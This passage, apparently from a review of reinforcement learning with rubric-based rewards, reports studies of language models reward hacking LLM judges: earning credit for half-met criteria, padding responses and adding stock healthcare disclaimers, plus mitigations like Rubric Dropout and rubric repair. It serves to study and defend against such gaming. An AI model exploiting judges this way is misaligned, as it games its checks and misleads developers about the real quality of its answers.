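For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers increasingly replace a single learned reward with a rubric or checklist. A language model judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets. This is again a weighted sum, so a response can fail the most important criterion and still score well. However, the criteria are readable, and a developer can check which ones earned the reward.

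In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied whether gains on a rubric are real. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. At regular intervals, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that three more capable models all rejected.

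With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On an outside medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge improved at first, then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving.

The judge's most common error, at 33% of 53,447 cases, was accepting a response that met only one of two requirements joined by AND in a single criterion. The reward formula can't correct this, because the judge makes the error before the formula combines the criterion scores. Splitting such a criterion in two would make each part easier to judge, but in a weighted sum the response would still earn partial credit for meeting only one.

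A better judge can't supply criteria that the rubric lacks. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a study that trained a model with a strong judge. After training, a judge using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. Completeness improved by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

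About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward a response for including something. A longer response has more chances to meet them, and nothing in the sum penalizes padding. Some criteria rewarded advice to see a healthcare provider, which a model can give in a standard disclaimer. Wang and colleagues had found the same shortcut with a learned reward model. Breaking a reward into readable parts therefore doesn't remove the incentive to exploit it.

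### Changing or repairing the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random subset of its criteria at each training step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. On average, training still rewards the same things, but the model can no longer rely on any one criterion being used at every step.

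They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and had a stronger judge grade them on questions from other benchmarks. The table shows its scores for the largest model:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

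Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a higher score than continuing to the end with dropout. But finding that point requires the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much as the training judge. As a cheaper signal, Mahmoud and colleagues have the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measure how much the model's probability of producing those responses falls when the rubric is removed. In all four of their main runs, this drop was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the checking models' score.

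Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout for the same reason they distort any operation that isn't idempotent. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also group similar criteria and keep or drop each group as a unit, which improved the stronger judge's scores further.

*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. This could address qualities missing from the rubric, which dropout cannot do. But adding a conciseness criterion to a weighted sum would help only if a long response lost more points on that criterion than its extra text could gain on the others.
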